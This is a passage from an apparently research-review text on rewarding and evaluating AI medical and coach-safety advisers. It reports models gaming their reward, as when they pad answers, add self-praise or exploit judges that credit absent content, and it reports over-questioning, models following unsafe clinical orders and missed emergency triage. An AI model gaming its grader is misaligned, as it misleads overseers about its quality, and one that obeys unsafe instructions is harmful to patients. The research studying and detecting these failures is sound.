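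The ProMed model asks unnecessary questions outside medicine. Ding and colleagues tested their models on general questions, some of which needed no clarification. The untrained model answered those directly 48% of the time, the ProMed model 34%, plain GRPO 31% and DPO only 9%. Ding and colleagues defend this as caution suited to high-stakes fields. The reward also encourages unnecessary questions, because it does not penalize asking and gives some credit even for facts irrelevant to the diagnosis.

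A more direct remedy is to reward the decision to stop. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, trained a model on 1,600 real conversations between pharmacists and patients. (They are a different team from the one behind TruthRL.) At each turn, another language model reads the rest of the conversation and lists what the pharmacist went on to find out. If nothing important was left, the right decision was to stop. Apart from a term for format and length, the reward is

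$$R = R_s\,(1 + \beta R_a)$$

R_s is 1 if the model correctly decides to continue or stop, and 0 otherwise. R_a is 1 for a question that targets something the pharmacist later learned, 0.5 for a relevant but vaguer question, and 0 for an irrelevant one. β sets how much question quality counts. Because the two terms multiply, a good question gets no reward if the model should have stopped.

The untrained 7-billion-parameter model stopped asking questions at the right time in 16% of cases, and the trained one did so in 93%. Without R_s in the reward, the figure was 2%. Training raised the share of precisely targeted questions from 13% to 41%, while imitation alone lowered it to 8%. The same kind of model graded both training and test, but the gap between 2% and 93% is too large to attribute to the grader. It seems developers can fix over-questioning by rewarding models for stopping as well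 as asking.

The method also copies the pharmacists' omissions. Wei and colleagues observe that the experts tended to finish in three to five turns, and suggest penalising any dialogue that omits a critical safety question, such as one about allergies. Yet they had to leave generic items such as pregnancy out of the list of targets, because the model might otherwise ask about them in every conversation. Careful pharmacists often do ask about pregnancy before recommending a medicine. Having a separate program check that the model asked a fixed list of mandatory questions would avoid the choice between missing safety questions and asking generic ones every time.

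### Rewarding diagnosis, questions and protocol together

*Murphy and Saenz* used patients whose hidden states were all known, but no developer of a real adviser has that information. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind JT-Safe-V2) used more realistic conversations. Its system, DoctorAgent-RL, trains a "doctor" model with 7 billion parameters to question a second language model that plays the patient from a hidden case file. *ResidencyRL* (2026) lists two similar projects that train on conversations with simulated patients, Doctor-R1 and Baichuan-M2.

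The doctor model first imitates 1,000 consultations and then trains with GRPO on a reward with three parts.

| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis and recommendation | 5 × (F1 of the diagnosis + F1 of the recommendation), counted in shared words |
| Information gathering | +1 for each question the patient answers, −2 for each one the patient refuses |
| Protocol | −2 for a badly formed question, −5 for no diagnosis within the allowed turns |

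A program can calculate most of this reward, but the point values seem wrong for safety. If the patient answers, a decisive question earns the same information point as a harmless one about breakfast. With a limit of ten turns, a model that asks two questions and gets everything right earns 10 + 2 = 12 points, while one that asks nine questions and gets its wording half right earns 5 + 9 = 14. Counting shared words also has BLEU's weakness of rewarding wrong answers that are worded similarly to the right one. For example, "type 1 diabetes" scores 0.67 against "type 2 diabetes".

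Training limits excessive questioning by letting the patient model refuse unhelpful questions and by giving each conversation a random limit of 2 to 10 turns, with a reminder of how many remain. In practice, the model did not drift towards endless questioning. The fully trained version scored 53.9 out of 100 on diagnosis and recommendations. The version trained by imitation alone asked more questions and scored 6.5% lower, while the version trained without imitation asked the fewest and scored 5.5% lower.

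Here too, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning shortened the conversations while the average rose. That may be a real improvement, but the refill task produced the same pattern while high-risk patients fared worse. Feng and colleagues break their results down by type of disease, not by urgency, so their results would not reveal such a decline.

The model also diagnosed 20 real patients, aged from their 20s to their 80s. Its diagnosis matched exactly for 14 of them (70%). With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%. Still, this is some of the only evidence here from people who might have described their symptoms badly.

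*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) puts a model in a simulated emergency department, where it searches patient records, runs decision rules and places orders through 24 software tools. The simulator logs every call. The 195 tasks have 2,255 yes-or-no criteria, 515 of which are critical to safety. The reward is the share of criteria the model meets, but it falls to zero if the model fails any safety-critical criterion.

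Dent tested two models that their developers have since replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 met every criterion in 24.8% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%. They broke at least one safety-critical criterion in 27.5% and 34.0% of attempts, respectively. On tasks with many steps, they almost never met every criterion (1.0% and 0%), mostly because each step was another chance to miss a required check.

Dent has not trained a model on HealthCraft and warns against using its reward for training as it stands. In a small trial of tasks where models should hold back, they passed 93% of the criteria, so those criteria would mostly reward restraint the models already had. The same trial still caught dangerous orders, such as insulin for a patient with alcoholic ketoacidosis in four of six attempts. On the long tasks, the gate would also set every reward in many GRPO groups to zero, leaving no differences to learn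 from.

The log may be the most useful part for other fields. Dent rewrote 44 criteria so that a program could check them against the log, then compared the program's results with a judge model's verdicts. The two disagreed 63 times, and in 46 of those cases the judge had approved an action that was not in the log. A coach operator could keep a similar log of the adviser's questions, the manual pages it opened and the driver's replies. A program could then withhold the reward whenever the adviser cleared a coach to continue without first asking which symbol was lit.

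## Does a higher reward mean better advice?

In the HealthCraft simulator, a judge model sometimes approved actions that were not in the log. In a test, such a mistake makes one score slightly wrong, but when the judge supplies the reward, the mistake also trains the model to write more answers like the one that benefited from it.

Researchers disagree about how much this harms the advice. Defenders of learned rewards and rubrics expect the score to track quality as long as the judge is good. Critics expect models to learn to exploit whatever errors the judge still makes, because an answer that exploits an error scores as high as a better answer and is often easier to write. The result is reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the advice doesn't improve. The two camps overlap. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how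 models exploit rubrics, and three of them had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*.

Reward gaming predates rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes earlier studies that found it in reward models trained on human preferences and in DPO. These studies also found that combining several reward models reduced the gaming but did not end it.

### A judge that misreads

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions, each with its own criteria. They trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same criteria to answers from different points in training. The panel's scores weren't used in training, so any gap between them and the judge's scores comes from how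 the judge applied the criteria.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit, and calculated what share of them the panel rejected:

$$E = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it.

| Training run | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the panel rejected |
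|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved. The panel's score for the medical model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the model trained with the weak judge also rose at first, from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The second half of training with the weak judge therefore reversed about a fifth of the gain, but the model still scored better than before training. The rate of undeserved credit grew similarly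 in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger model does not prevent the problem.

A developer could easily miss the difference between these judges. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical experts on answers written by GPT-4 models, the weak judge had an F1 score of 76 and the strong one 80. But in training, the weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one. A judge's agreement with experts on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how well it will grade answers that training has selected because it scores them highly.

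The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. The coach examples here are invented.

- **Crediting part of a criterion (36%).** The criterion requires the answer to say both "stop" and "call control", and the answer mentions only control.
- **Crediting something unstated (35%).** The answer calls brake warnings serious, and the judge infers that it tells the driver to stop.
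- **Crediting the right topic (29%).** The criterion asks what a dashed amber circle means, and the answer discusses warning lights in general.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for points that a judge awards for content entirely missing from the answer. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still awards the points.

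To measure this, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied one criterion, while leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o mini still gave credit for the criterion in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In a control test, GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks and kept the required content. GPT-4o mini then gave credit in 93.1% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o mini's rate by only 11 points more than deleting general remarks did. The sample may exaggerate the fault, because some of the answers may not have deserved credit in the first place.

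One undeserved credit can make GRPO reinforce an answer it would otherwise discourage. Suppose four answers to the coach driver score 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The first answer asks which symbol is lit. The second only observes that symbols vary between vehicles, but the judge gives it the same 0.2 for asking. The second answer's advantage is therefore +0.90, when it would have been −0.90 without that 0.2.

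### How a model finds a judge's weakness

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known bias at a time. (They are a different team from the one behind ExpressMind.) Their training reward was

$$r = r_{\text{judge}} + 0.5\,b$$

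where r_judge is the ordinary rubric score and b is 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature. They tested four features: particular words, a fixed layout, good wishes to the user, and praise of the answer itself. For a coach adviser, the third might be ending every reply with "have a safe journey".

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, with extra reward for answers that contained a certain feature, such as good wishes or self-praise. In six of the eight combinations of task set and feature, the model learned to exploit the extra reward, and the ordinary rubric score stalled or fell while the total reward rose. On HealthBench this began at step 68 for good wishes, step 91 for particular words and step 460 for self-praise. The model learned to exploit a feature sooner if its good answers already contained that feature about as often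 as its bad ones did. Early in training, good wishes were equally common in both, while self-praise was more common in bad answers, so rewarding good answers initially discouraged it.

The planted biases also differed in how much damage they did. Training without a planted bias raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for particular words, the score rose only to 44.4, and with a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. These experiments are good evidence of how reward hacking develops once a judge has a bias, but they don't measure how large an ordinary judge's biases are, because the researchers chose the size of the bonus.

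Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training log and looks for the step where hacking began. It has access to the questions, answers, criteria and total scores, but not to which part of a score came from the planted bias. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six, probably because a single reply that ends with "have a safe journey" looks harmless. The habit is obvious only when one compares early answers with late ones. The agent can help a developer decide when to stop and investigate, but it does not repair the reward.

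Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that requires no second judge. They show the model the criteria, let it write an answer, and then compare how likely the model is to write that answer with and without the criteria. While training is working, the two probabilities move closer together. In the runs with a weak judge, the probabilities stopped converging at about the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer could end training there instead of waiting for the judge's score to level off.

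### Paying for evidence

A stronger judge addresses misreading directly, but even the strong judge's new credit was 15% to 28% undeserved. Fan and Yoon instead change what the judge has to check. For each criterion k, their judge gives three scores between 0 and 1, and the answer gets the lowest:

$$\rho_k = \min(u_k^{\text{sat}},\ u_k^{\text{cov}},\ u_k^{\text{sup}})$$

The first score is for satisfying the criterion, the second for containing the required information or action, and the third for having evidence behind it. An answer that only says symbols vary should get 0 on the second score, even if the judge gives it a high first score. Padding or straying from the topic can reduce the rubric reward by up to half.

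All three scores still come from one judge, so a single misreading could affect all of them. Fan and Yoon therefore add a multiple-choice quiz on facts the answer should contain. A small model takes the quiz after seeing only the answer, and its results count towards the reward. Between stages of training, the system also rewrites vague criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the model being trained keeps failing.

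PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, is the cleanest test because it has an answer key. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-e2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 44.2% | 48.0% |
| GRPO with a fixed rubric | 72.4% | 70.0% | 51.6% |
| Best of three other training algorithms | 76.6% | 76.6% | 70.8% |
| MetaRubric | 78.4% | 76.8% | 72.0% |

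The gains are 6 to 20 points over plain GRPO. They are 0.2 to 1.8 points over the best rival algorithm, and each of these figures comes from a single training run, so luck could explain them. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest questions, removing the evidence checks lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 13.0 to 11.8. Fan and Yoon judge their remedy mainly by such benchmark scores, which don't measure how much vacuous credit remains, so the checks are sensible but not proven to have fixed the problem.

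### Criteria that leave something out

Even a judge that applies the criteria perfectly can reward a worse answer if the criteria don't mention what is wrong with it. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the criteria, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4% when it did not.

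The next table gives the panel's ratings without criteria, on a scale from 1 to 7, before and after training.

| Quality | The study's own medical questions | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56, 5.63 | 4.60, 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85, 4.00 | 4.78, 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71, 2.80 | 5.42, 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91, 4.82 | 5.82, 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76, 5.61 | 5.11, 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91, 3.89 | 4.64, 4.41 |

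Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to an imbalance in the criteria. In their set, 90.2% of the weight is on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% is on criteria that require the absence of errors or other faults. An expert can list what an answer should contain, but can hardly list everything that might be wrong with it. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

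Safety disclaimers improved more than any other kind of content. The model learned to add sentences such as "consult a healthcare provider", and it met 60.4% of the criteria for disclaimers after training, up from 25.6%. But the panel's safety rating went down slightly. A coach operator who rewards safety reminders could likewise get more reminders without safer advice.

HealthBench is more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence, and the reversal there is much weaker. When the panel judged without criteria, it chose the untrained model in about 57% of the cases where a majority had a preference, and the overall rating fell by only a quarter of a point. This fits the explanation, although the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

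The panel's instructions also favoured the untrained model's style. The panel had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness is based on the number of false claims, so a longer answer with the same error rate gets a lower rating. Error rates hardly changed as answers satisfied more of the presence criteria. The models made more false claims mainly because they made more claims, not because they became less knowledgeable. The additional false claims can still harm a driver who acts on them.

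### A sum that rewards coverage

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal and attributes it to rewards that add up points. Under such a reward, a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points with advice nobody asked for.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical questions and graded the results in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria specific to each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, which was not used in training. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. For the 4-billion-parameter model, training on a weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training, about 60% of the drop in appropriateness came within the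 first 50 of 300 steps.

In one case, a user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In another, the reply advised calling an ambulance only after more than 2,000 characters. Answer D in the coach example has the same fault, and a weighted sum encourages it.

The team measured the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed, in points out of 100. ProRubric is the paper's alternative to the weighted sum.

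| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

With the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice from an answer lowers the reward by less than merely rewording the answer changes it. A developer could run this test on a rubric in an afternoon, before paying for training.

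ProRubric sorts a question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a proper procedure. A group earns its points only if the answer satisfies everything in it:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here q_i is 1 if the answer meets criterion i, I_k is the set of criteria in group k, and w̃_k is the sum of their absolute weights. Each group also has a failure clause, such as one for delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

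The coach rubric could have two groups of criteria. The first, worth 11 points, would require the answer to say "stop" and not to say that the journey can continue. The second, worth 8, would require it to include contact with control and the checks, and not to invent a rule.

| Answer | Weighted sum | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| A: carry on carefully | 0 | 0 |
| B: stop, call, check | 1.0 | 1.0 |
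| C: ask a professional | 0.3 | 0 |
| D: stop, buried, false citation | 0.7 | 0.58 |
| Stop, call, check, then finish the journey | 0.4 | 0.42 |

If the first group has a failure clause for burying the instruction to stop, D, the harmless referral, drops to 0. The answer that sends the driver back onto the road still scores 0.42, because points add up across groups, so its lead over the referral grows. An error that could kill someone needs a gate on the whole reward, not just on its own group.

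### How much the arithmetic explains

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this explanation by changing one thing at a time. Each score is an average over three training runs, except the untrained model's.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
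| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion for appropriateness added | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with a light KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Limiting the length did not help, so length by itself is not the cause. Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help either, which suggests that a safety manager can't fix a rubric just by giving "stop" more points. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, so the arithmetic accounts for only about a third of the loss in this test.

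Adding one criterion, which asks the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 points on the appropriateness test. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation about missing criteria, although the new criterion resembles the test closely enough to inflate the result. Combining it with ProRubric raised appropriateness to 43.1, still 11 points below the untrained model.

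ProRubric did no better than letting the judge read the whole list and give one mark, the method that also worked best in *Rubrics as Rewards*. ProRubric's advantage is that an engineer can see which group an answer failed. With the light KL penalty, the model trained with ProRubric kept nearly half of its gain in coverage and lost about a third as much appropriateness as it did without the penalty. These figures are more encouraging than the paper's claim that a KL penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning.

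Supervised fine-tuning did best on this test. The team fine-tuned the same model on published answers, each the highest-scoring of six samples under a rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score was about the same as ProRubric's (35.1 against 34.7). The rubric was used to select the examples, but the model wasn't trained to maximize its rubric score, so it had no opportunity to learn to exploit the rubric's weaknesses. However, its MedQA score fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, a drop that ProRubric avoided. *Rubrics as Rewards* had found fine-tuning on expert answers to be the worst method on HealthBench, so the result probably depends on the quality of the examples. Still, it is worth trying a rubric to select good answers for fine-tuning before using it as a reward.

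On a broader measure that covers four fields, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16 in creative writing. None of the four studies tested transport advice, but a question about brakes resembles the medical questions because one decision matters far more than the rest.

### Do preference and computed rewards share these faults?

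Rewards learned from preferences can fail in three ways. A reward model doesn't account for anything the raters failed to notice, such as a false citation. It can misjudge answers unlike those it learned from, and it can reward length and formatting if the raters did. DPO gives a model less opportunity to exploit errors in a reward model, but the preference pairs can still teach unwanted behavior, as when the medical-image model learned to copy the length of its reference answers.

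Rewards computed by a program mostly avoid misreading the advice, except where the program has to search free text for a word such as "stop". A bigger problem is that the program rewards only what somebody thought to check. It can also reward an answer for covering every option, as one version of the aviation classifier's rule did by rewarding a list of all ten codes. Even an exact reward doesn't guarantee improvement where it matters most, since high-risk patients fared worse in the prescription-refill task.

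### Grading with the score hidden

So far, the evidence supports both the defenders' claim that a better judge helps a great deal and the critics' claim that it is not enough. But nearly all of this evidence comes from model judges, and their verdicts conflict. In comparisons without a rubric, excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric model over the untrained one about two thirds of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model 80% of the time. On HealthBench's physician-labelled examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was close to the average physician's overall (0.62 against 0.65) but well below on complex answers (0.45 against 0.57). None of those examples came from models trained to score well with a judge.

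Blind grading by experts would be a better test. A developer would save copies of the model throughout a training run and have each copy answer the same questions, along with the untrained model and a fine-tuned one. Experts would grade the answers in random order, using the manual, without knowing which model wrote an answer or how the judge had scored it. With 200 questions, five copies and two experts each spending five minutes per answer, the grading would take about 170 hours. The two comparison models would add about 70 more.

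If the defenders are right, the experts' marks will rise for as long as the judge's score does, whereas the critics expect the marks to level off or fall while the judge's score keeps rising. If the marks fall, the experts' notes should show whether the judge misread the answers, the criteria didn't cover a fault, or extra material made up for the points lost to a wrong decision.

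## What would show that advice has become safer?

If the experts' blind marks rise along with the judge's score, the coach operator knows that the average answer has improved, but not whether dangerous answers have become rarer. Researchers disagree about how strongly a better average indicates fewer dangerous answers.

Fewer mistakes mean fewer dangerous ones if dangerous mistakes remain about the same share of the total. Some therefore treat a higher average score as evidence of safety, but critics reply that training can change that share. Suppose a model gets 900 out of 1,000 questions right, and 10 of its 100 mistakes are dangerous. After more training it gets 950 right, but 20 of its 50 mistakes are dangerous. Its average has risen by five percentage points, and it gives dangerous advice twice as often.

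In simulation, Murphy and Saenz's refill model produced better results on average but worse results for high-risk patients. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to advise the public, also did badly on serious cases. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the product's first independent safety test, in which researchers wrote 60 cases and varied the context of each in 16 ways, for a total of 960 conversations. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the product directed 52% of true emergencies to later outpatient care, even though its explanations sometimes identified the warning signs. An average over all 960 conversations would have made this failure less visible.

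*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) scored 34 models on radiology questions, counted high-risk errors and dangerous overconfidence separately from accuracy, and found that the three did not change together. The critics are therefore right that an average cannot replace a safety measure, although a falling average is still a good reason to pause and investigate.

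### What each measure can show

| Measure | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Graders usually prefer the new answers | How bad the losing answers are, and whether both were unsafe |
| Exact match | More answers agree with a known answer | Which of the remaining errors are dangerous |
| Rubric score | Answers meet more of the listed criteria | Faults nobody listed, and dangers that other merits offset |
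| Worst result over repeated answers | The model does well every time it gets the question | How it handles other questions |
| High-risk score | The model does well where bad advice could cause serious harm | Whether it is overcautious elsewhere |
| Over-refusal rate | The model helps when it safely can | Whether the help is right |
| Calibration error | Stated confidence matches accuracy on average | Confident errors on a rare topic |

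A model that states 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time overall has a calibration error of zero, even if it is right only half the time on questions about brakes. The operator has to calculate calibration error separately for brake questions to detect this.

Tests should collect several answers to each question, because a driver will get only one of the answers the model might give. Suppose one model gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time on every question, while a second always gives a dangerous answer to 5% of the questions and never to the rest. Both have the same average rate of dangerous answers. But if each model answers every question ten times, the first gives at least one dangerous answer to about 40% of the questions, and the second to only 5%. The second model is easier to repair, because an engineer can find the questions it gets wrong and correct its answers.

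A high-risk score also has to count what an answer leaves out. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that 76.6% of severely harmful errors were omissions, such as a test or treatment the model failed to recommend. A checker that looks only for dangerous instructions would miss these errors and would pass answer C, which never tells the driver to stop.

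Counting referrals is not enough either. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* examined 908 answers from four models to 227 real patient queries. Fewer than 1% had neither a disclaimer nor a referral, and for three of the models, 88% or 89% of answers contained an explicit or urgent referral. The referrals became more urgent as the queries did, as a safety manager would want. But to find needless referrals, someone has to decide for each question whether a referral was necessary.

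### Which versions to compare

A developer has to rule out simpler explanations before crediting a gain in safety to the reward. The test needs at least four versions of the same model: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model with retrieval, and that same system after reinforcement learning. The gain from the third version to the fourth is the most the developer can credit to the reward.

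The developer then retrains with one part of the reward removed at a time. If dropping the penalty for invented rules changes nothing, the penalty probably had no effect. This test can mislead when two parts overlap. If a rubric item and a program both reward the instruction to stop, removing only one may make no difference, so the developer should also try removing both. Each version needs several training runs, because two runs of the same method can differ as much as runs of two different methods.

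When an operator compares an old model with a new one, everything else has to stay the same. In the radiology study, the conditions of use, such as whether the prompt contained good evidence, explained more of the variation in high-risk errors than the model family did. If the operator tests the old model without the manual and the new one with it, the test mostly measures the effect of the manual.

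*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* made this kind of comparison for clinical guidelines, running the same base models with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the share of answers with a citation that led to a real source rose from 0% to between 51% and 89%. An automated judge found invented content in 42% of answers without retrieval and 4% with it. Human raters were not supposed to know which system had written an answer, but they could tell, evidently because retrieval leaves visible traces, so the researchers based their conclusions mainly on counts from the retrieval logs. A coach operator could make blind grading easier by giving every version the same layout and citation format, although graders will still be able to recognize an adviser without the manual.

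The judge that supplied the reward must not grade the final test, for the reasons in the previous section. The test should not share questions with the training data, and changing "60 km remain" to "40 km remain" does not make a new question. All wordings of one situation should go in either the training data or the test, not both. The developer should choose which measures to use and which checkpoint to test before seeing the results.

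### How many clean answers are enough?

The aviation classifier's exact matches rose from 4 to 18 out of 100 reports. A test on a sample gives only an estimate of the true rate, and the Wilson formula turns that estimate into a 95% interval, a range built so that it contains the true rate in about 95% of such tests:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

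Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. For 4 out of 100 the interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, and for 18 out of 100 from 11.7% to 26.7%. The intervals do not overlap, but if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the improvement could be from about 5 to 23 points.

Small tests of unsafe advice have the same problem. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* found safety concerns in 6 of 40 answers from ChatGPT and 8 of 40 from Claude. The intervals, 7.1% to 29.1% and 10.5% to 34.8%, overlap too much to call either one safer. Gemini, with 25 of 40, was clearly worse than both. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, 28 of 300 answers about nerve pain in diabetes were unsafe, and the researchers found no significant difference between five chatbots. They warn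 that this doesn't show the five are equally safe, because a difference would be hard to detect with so few unsafe answers.

Detecting a drop in errors takes far more questions when the errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dangerous answers from 2% to 1%, a developer needs about 2,300 questions for each version of the model, if the versions answer separate sets. Giving both versions the same questions can reduce that number somewhat.

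A test with no dangerous answers at all does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test has not ruled out with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean trials | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 |
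| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

If drivers ask 50,000 questions about warning lights a year, a dangerous-answer rate of 1 in 100 means 500 dangerous answers, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means five. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no dangerous answers, or about 47,000 with one.

Even those numbers hold only if the trials are independent and resemble what drivers will ask, and the graders catch every dangerous answer. Asking 300 questions a hundred times each yields 30,000 answers, but they cover only 300 questions. If the graders overlook half of all dangerous answers, 300 trials in which they flag none rule out only rates above about 2%. A search for wordings that make the model fail, like the one Müller and colleagues used for ships, is an excellent way to find faults, but it doesn't give a failure rate because nobody knows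 how often drivers would use those wordings.

### Ten million answers and a safety reminder

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026), from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, is the largest recent test of this kind. It tested whether language models follow unsafe orders, and appeared as a preprint in March and in *Communications Medicine* in September. In one case, a patient's notes called for repeat blood tests within a week, but the model was asked not to arrange them, to reduce workload. It then chose one of four actions, two of which counted as potentially harmful.

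The study had 601 cases. The researchers made 501 of them by varying 50 invented templates and adapted the other 100 from real hospital discharge notes. Each case came with a neutral framing or one of six kinds of pressure, such as an order from a superior or an assurance that someone else would take responsibility. Some prompts contained a short reminder to "verify or escalate rather than proceed" if a choice conflicted with safety. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* reports that the team tried three versions of the reminder and ran every combination ten times. The 20 models gave 10,096,800 answers in total.

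| Cases | Harmful choices without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Adapted from discharge notes | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The rate fell in 19 of the 20 models. Pressure mattered less than one might expect. An order from a superior raised harmful choices by less than two points over the neutral framing, so most of the harmful choices followed from the request alone. (The preprint's figures for the separate kinds of pressure don't average to its totals, so their exact size is doubtful.)

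The overall figures depend on the mix of cases. If half the cases had come from discharge notes, the rates in the table would give about 29% without a reminder and 16% with one. The researchers calculated their interval for the overall reduction, 6.4 to 6.5 points, as if all ten million answers were separate observations. Each case supplied 16,800 of them, so the interval is far too narrow for predicting results on new cases. If all the answers to each case agreed, a rate of 24.5% on 100 cases would have an interval of about 17% to 34%.

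The published version also measured consistency. Market Business News reports that in 80.4% of the groups of ten runs, all ten answers fell into the same category. A model that chose the harmful action every time would also get a perfect score on this measure. In the remaining fifth of groups, a single run could be misleading, and some of those groups included both safe and harmful choices.

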